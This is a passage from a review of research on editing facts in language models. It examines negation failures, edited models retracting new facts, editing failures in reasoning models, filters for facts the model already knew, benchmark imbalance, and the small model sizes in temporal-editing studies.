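| NAMET | 98.4 | 70.2 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 7.2 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 78.0 | 5.4 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 5.0 |

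On CounterFact, the models answered at least two-thirds of the negated prompts with the new object. They did so for 83 to 89 percent of the prompts on ZsRE, 52 to 65 percent on MQuAKE, and only 4 to 8 percent on WikiCounterfact, so the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is overstated. LTI, which reduced overfitting in EVOKE, hardly helped with negation.

The researchers also reversed the test by editing in the statement that her mother language is not English and then asking what her mother language is. The models still gave the new object, English in this example, in 76 to 86 percent of cases on CounterFact and 34 to 56 percent on WikiCounterfact.

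The position of "not" largely explains these failures. It comes after the subject, so, like a date in the same position, it can't affect the key, and the edited matrix returns the same value with or without it. The editor also never trained that value to work with negated prompts.

Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that precise editing inherently encourages shortcuts. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. Their results are consistent with the edited model linking the subject directly to the new object. But their tables contain no negation scores for unedited models, which may also handle "not" badly. The problem could also come from the choice of training prompts rather than from weight editing. PRISM Edit already trains one vector on prompts with different right answers, and an editing method could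 add a negated prompt in the same way.

The true-or-false results are harder to interpret. The correct answer for every edited statement is "true", so the score also depends on a model's general tendency to answer "true". The researchers excluded statements that a model labelled true both before and after the edit. By their description, they kept those it labelled true only before the edit, which lowers the score. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B labelled only 27 to 37 percent of the new facts true, much less than Llama 3 did. On WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 labelled 65.8 percent true after AlphaEdit's edits, about the same as its 65.4 percent on plain prompts.

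### When the model keeps writing

A longer reply gives a model more chances to contradict an edit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often an edited model states the new fact and then takes it back. In their example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then corrects the location to Paris. With Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 4.1 to 29.3 percent of replies to direct questions, depending on the editing method. It happened more often when prompts mentioned both answers and asked for more about the subject.

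They argue that inserting isolated facts causes the problem, whichever algorithm is used. As evidence, they started unedited models' replies with the new answer. The rest of Qwen2.5 7B's reply rejected that answer in 95.6 percent of cases, but in only 6.6 percent when the prompt included an invented story explaining the change. The first figure is weak evidence against editing, because nothing in the unedited model supports the false answer, so correcting it is sensible. The second figure is more useful, because an editor can supply the true story behind a real handover.

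The paper's own method, CODE, trains the model on such stories. A copy of the unedited model is given the story and acts as the teacher, and the edited model learns to reason the same way without being given the story. In the main comparison on false facts, CODE's models took back the new fact in 4.4 to 11.9 percent of cases.

Models trained to reason before answering create further problems. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They counted an edit as successful only if the final answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the edited fact. They describe three ways to fail:

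- **Structural collapse.** The model stops producing reasoning in the required format. In Vision-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the share of correctly formatted replies was zero after fine-tuning, LoRA (a cheaper form of fine-tuning) or WISE.
- **Cognitive dissonance.** The reasoning mentions the new fact and then rejects it because of what the image shows. With the fact in the prompt, Vision-R1 succeeded in 57.2 percent of cases when the image was compatible with the edit and in 10.8 percent when it wasn't.
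- **Shallow internalisation.** The edit works only for the original wording or image. GRACE succeeded on 91.2 percent of the original questions in Qwen2.5-VL and on 0.2 percent of reworded ones.

WISE scored up to 99 points higher on Vision-R1 under teacher forcing than when the model generated text freely. LoRA left no correctly formatted replies but still succeeded on 76.8 percent of reworded questions by the stricter measure, so a broken format does not always mean that reasoning has stopped. The evidence for shallow internalisation is also less specific to reasoning, because Qwen2.5-VL was not trained to reason before it answers.

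The figures for cognitive dissonance don't apply directly to text-only models, because these models have no image to contradict an edit. Their memory of the old fact can have a similar effect, though. Ren and colleagues saw this in replies that returned to the outdated fact during the reasoning.

Some text-only methods train the reasoning as well as the answer. *EtCon* (2025) has the model write reasoning steps that lead to the new answer without mentioning an update, then trains it on those steps and the exact new fact. CoT2Edit, which retrieves facts and adds them to the prompt, also handles facts written as ordinary prose. Fu and colleagues report more than 80 percent accuracy on such facts with all three models they tested.

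### Did the model know the old fact?

Historical scores raise a further problem, because a model can forget only what it knew.

Before editing GPT-J, Zhao and colleagues tested it on each old and new fact, using several wordings of each question. They kept a change only if the model answered every question about the old fact correctly and every question about the new one wrongly. This cut AToKe from 8,819 chains to 144 for single edits and 112 for repeated edits. The filter is strict and also removes changes that GPT-J had already learned, so the model may have learned some of the facts in the other 98 percent. Still, low historical scores must partly reflect facts that the model never learned. Even the newer Llama 3.1 8B, before any edit, correctly answered fewer than a fifth of the dated historical questions in Yamamoto and Kawahara's test.

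The filter's effect on editing scores is uncertain because of an apparent labelling error. Zhao and colleagues report these percentages.

| AToKe test | Current, all chains | Current, filtered | Historical, all chains | Historical, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 99.95 | 90.97 | 20.25 | 29.86 |
| Repeated edits | 99.93 | 87.50 | 23.22 | 34.82 |

The caption attributes all these scores to SPIKE. But the four figures for all chains match the published results for ROME with METO to the second decimal. On MTKE, SPIKE's historical score was more than four times that of ROME with METO, so SPIKE is unlikely to have scored only 20.25 on AToKe.

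If the filtered scores are also for ROME with METO, the model lost about 70 percent of the old answers it had known, even though METO included those answers in the edit. That would be good evidence of real forgetting. If the filtered scores are for SPIKE, the table compares two methods and doesn't show what the filter changed.

### What the benchmarks ask about

AToKe is also a poor measure of how well editors update facts about presidents and prime ministers. One relation, "playsFor", makes up 83.43 percent of its chains, and five of its nine relations each make up less than half a percent, or fewer than 45 chains. An editor that handled every team change correctly and failed on everything else would score over 83 percent. Even within "playsFor", a new team doesn't always replace the old one, because a footballer can play for a club and a national team at the same time.

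MTKE is more balanced, with no relation making up more than about a third of either part, but its filtered tests are small. In the TimeConflict experiments, 433 of the 1,000 records are about employers, positions held or sports teams.

TimeConflict's scores avoid teacher forcing because Huang and colleagues looked for the right name in text that the edited model generated. However, a reply can pass this test even if the judge in Yang's study would reject it. For example, a reply naming both John Tory and Olivia Chow would contain the right answer for either date. PRISM Edit's joint scores could therefore be lower under a test that graded the whole reply.

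### From small models to current ones

The main temporal results rest on a few models, most of them small and several years old.

| Model | Parameters | Main temporal results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | PRISM Edit and its rivals |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | AToKe, MTKE, and PRISM Edit and its rivals |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Temporal heads (7 billion only) and steering |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | Tracing of dated facts, and PRISM Edit and its rivals |
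| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | PRISM Edit and its rivals |

No comparison of weight editors on dated facts uses a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter results come from steering and fine-tuning experiments that don't test whether one model keeps both answers.

These experiments do show that a transformer can store both a current and a historical answer in its weights and give each for the right date. Limits that come from reading text left to right, such as the one on words after the subject, should also apply to larger models of the same type.

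Success rates don't transfer reliably from one model to another, as AlphaEdit's very different results on GPT-J and Llama 3 show. A larger model might use dates more consistently, which would help a method like PRISM Edit. But it might also have stronger memories of the old fact and write longer reasoning, which would give it more chances to undo the edit. We can't tell from the existing scores which effect would be larger.
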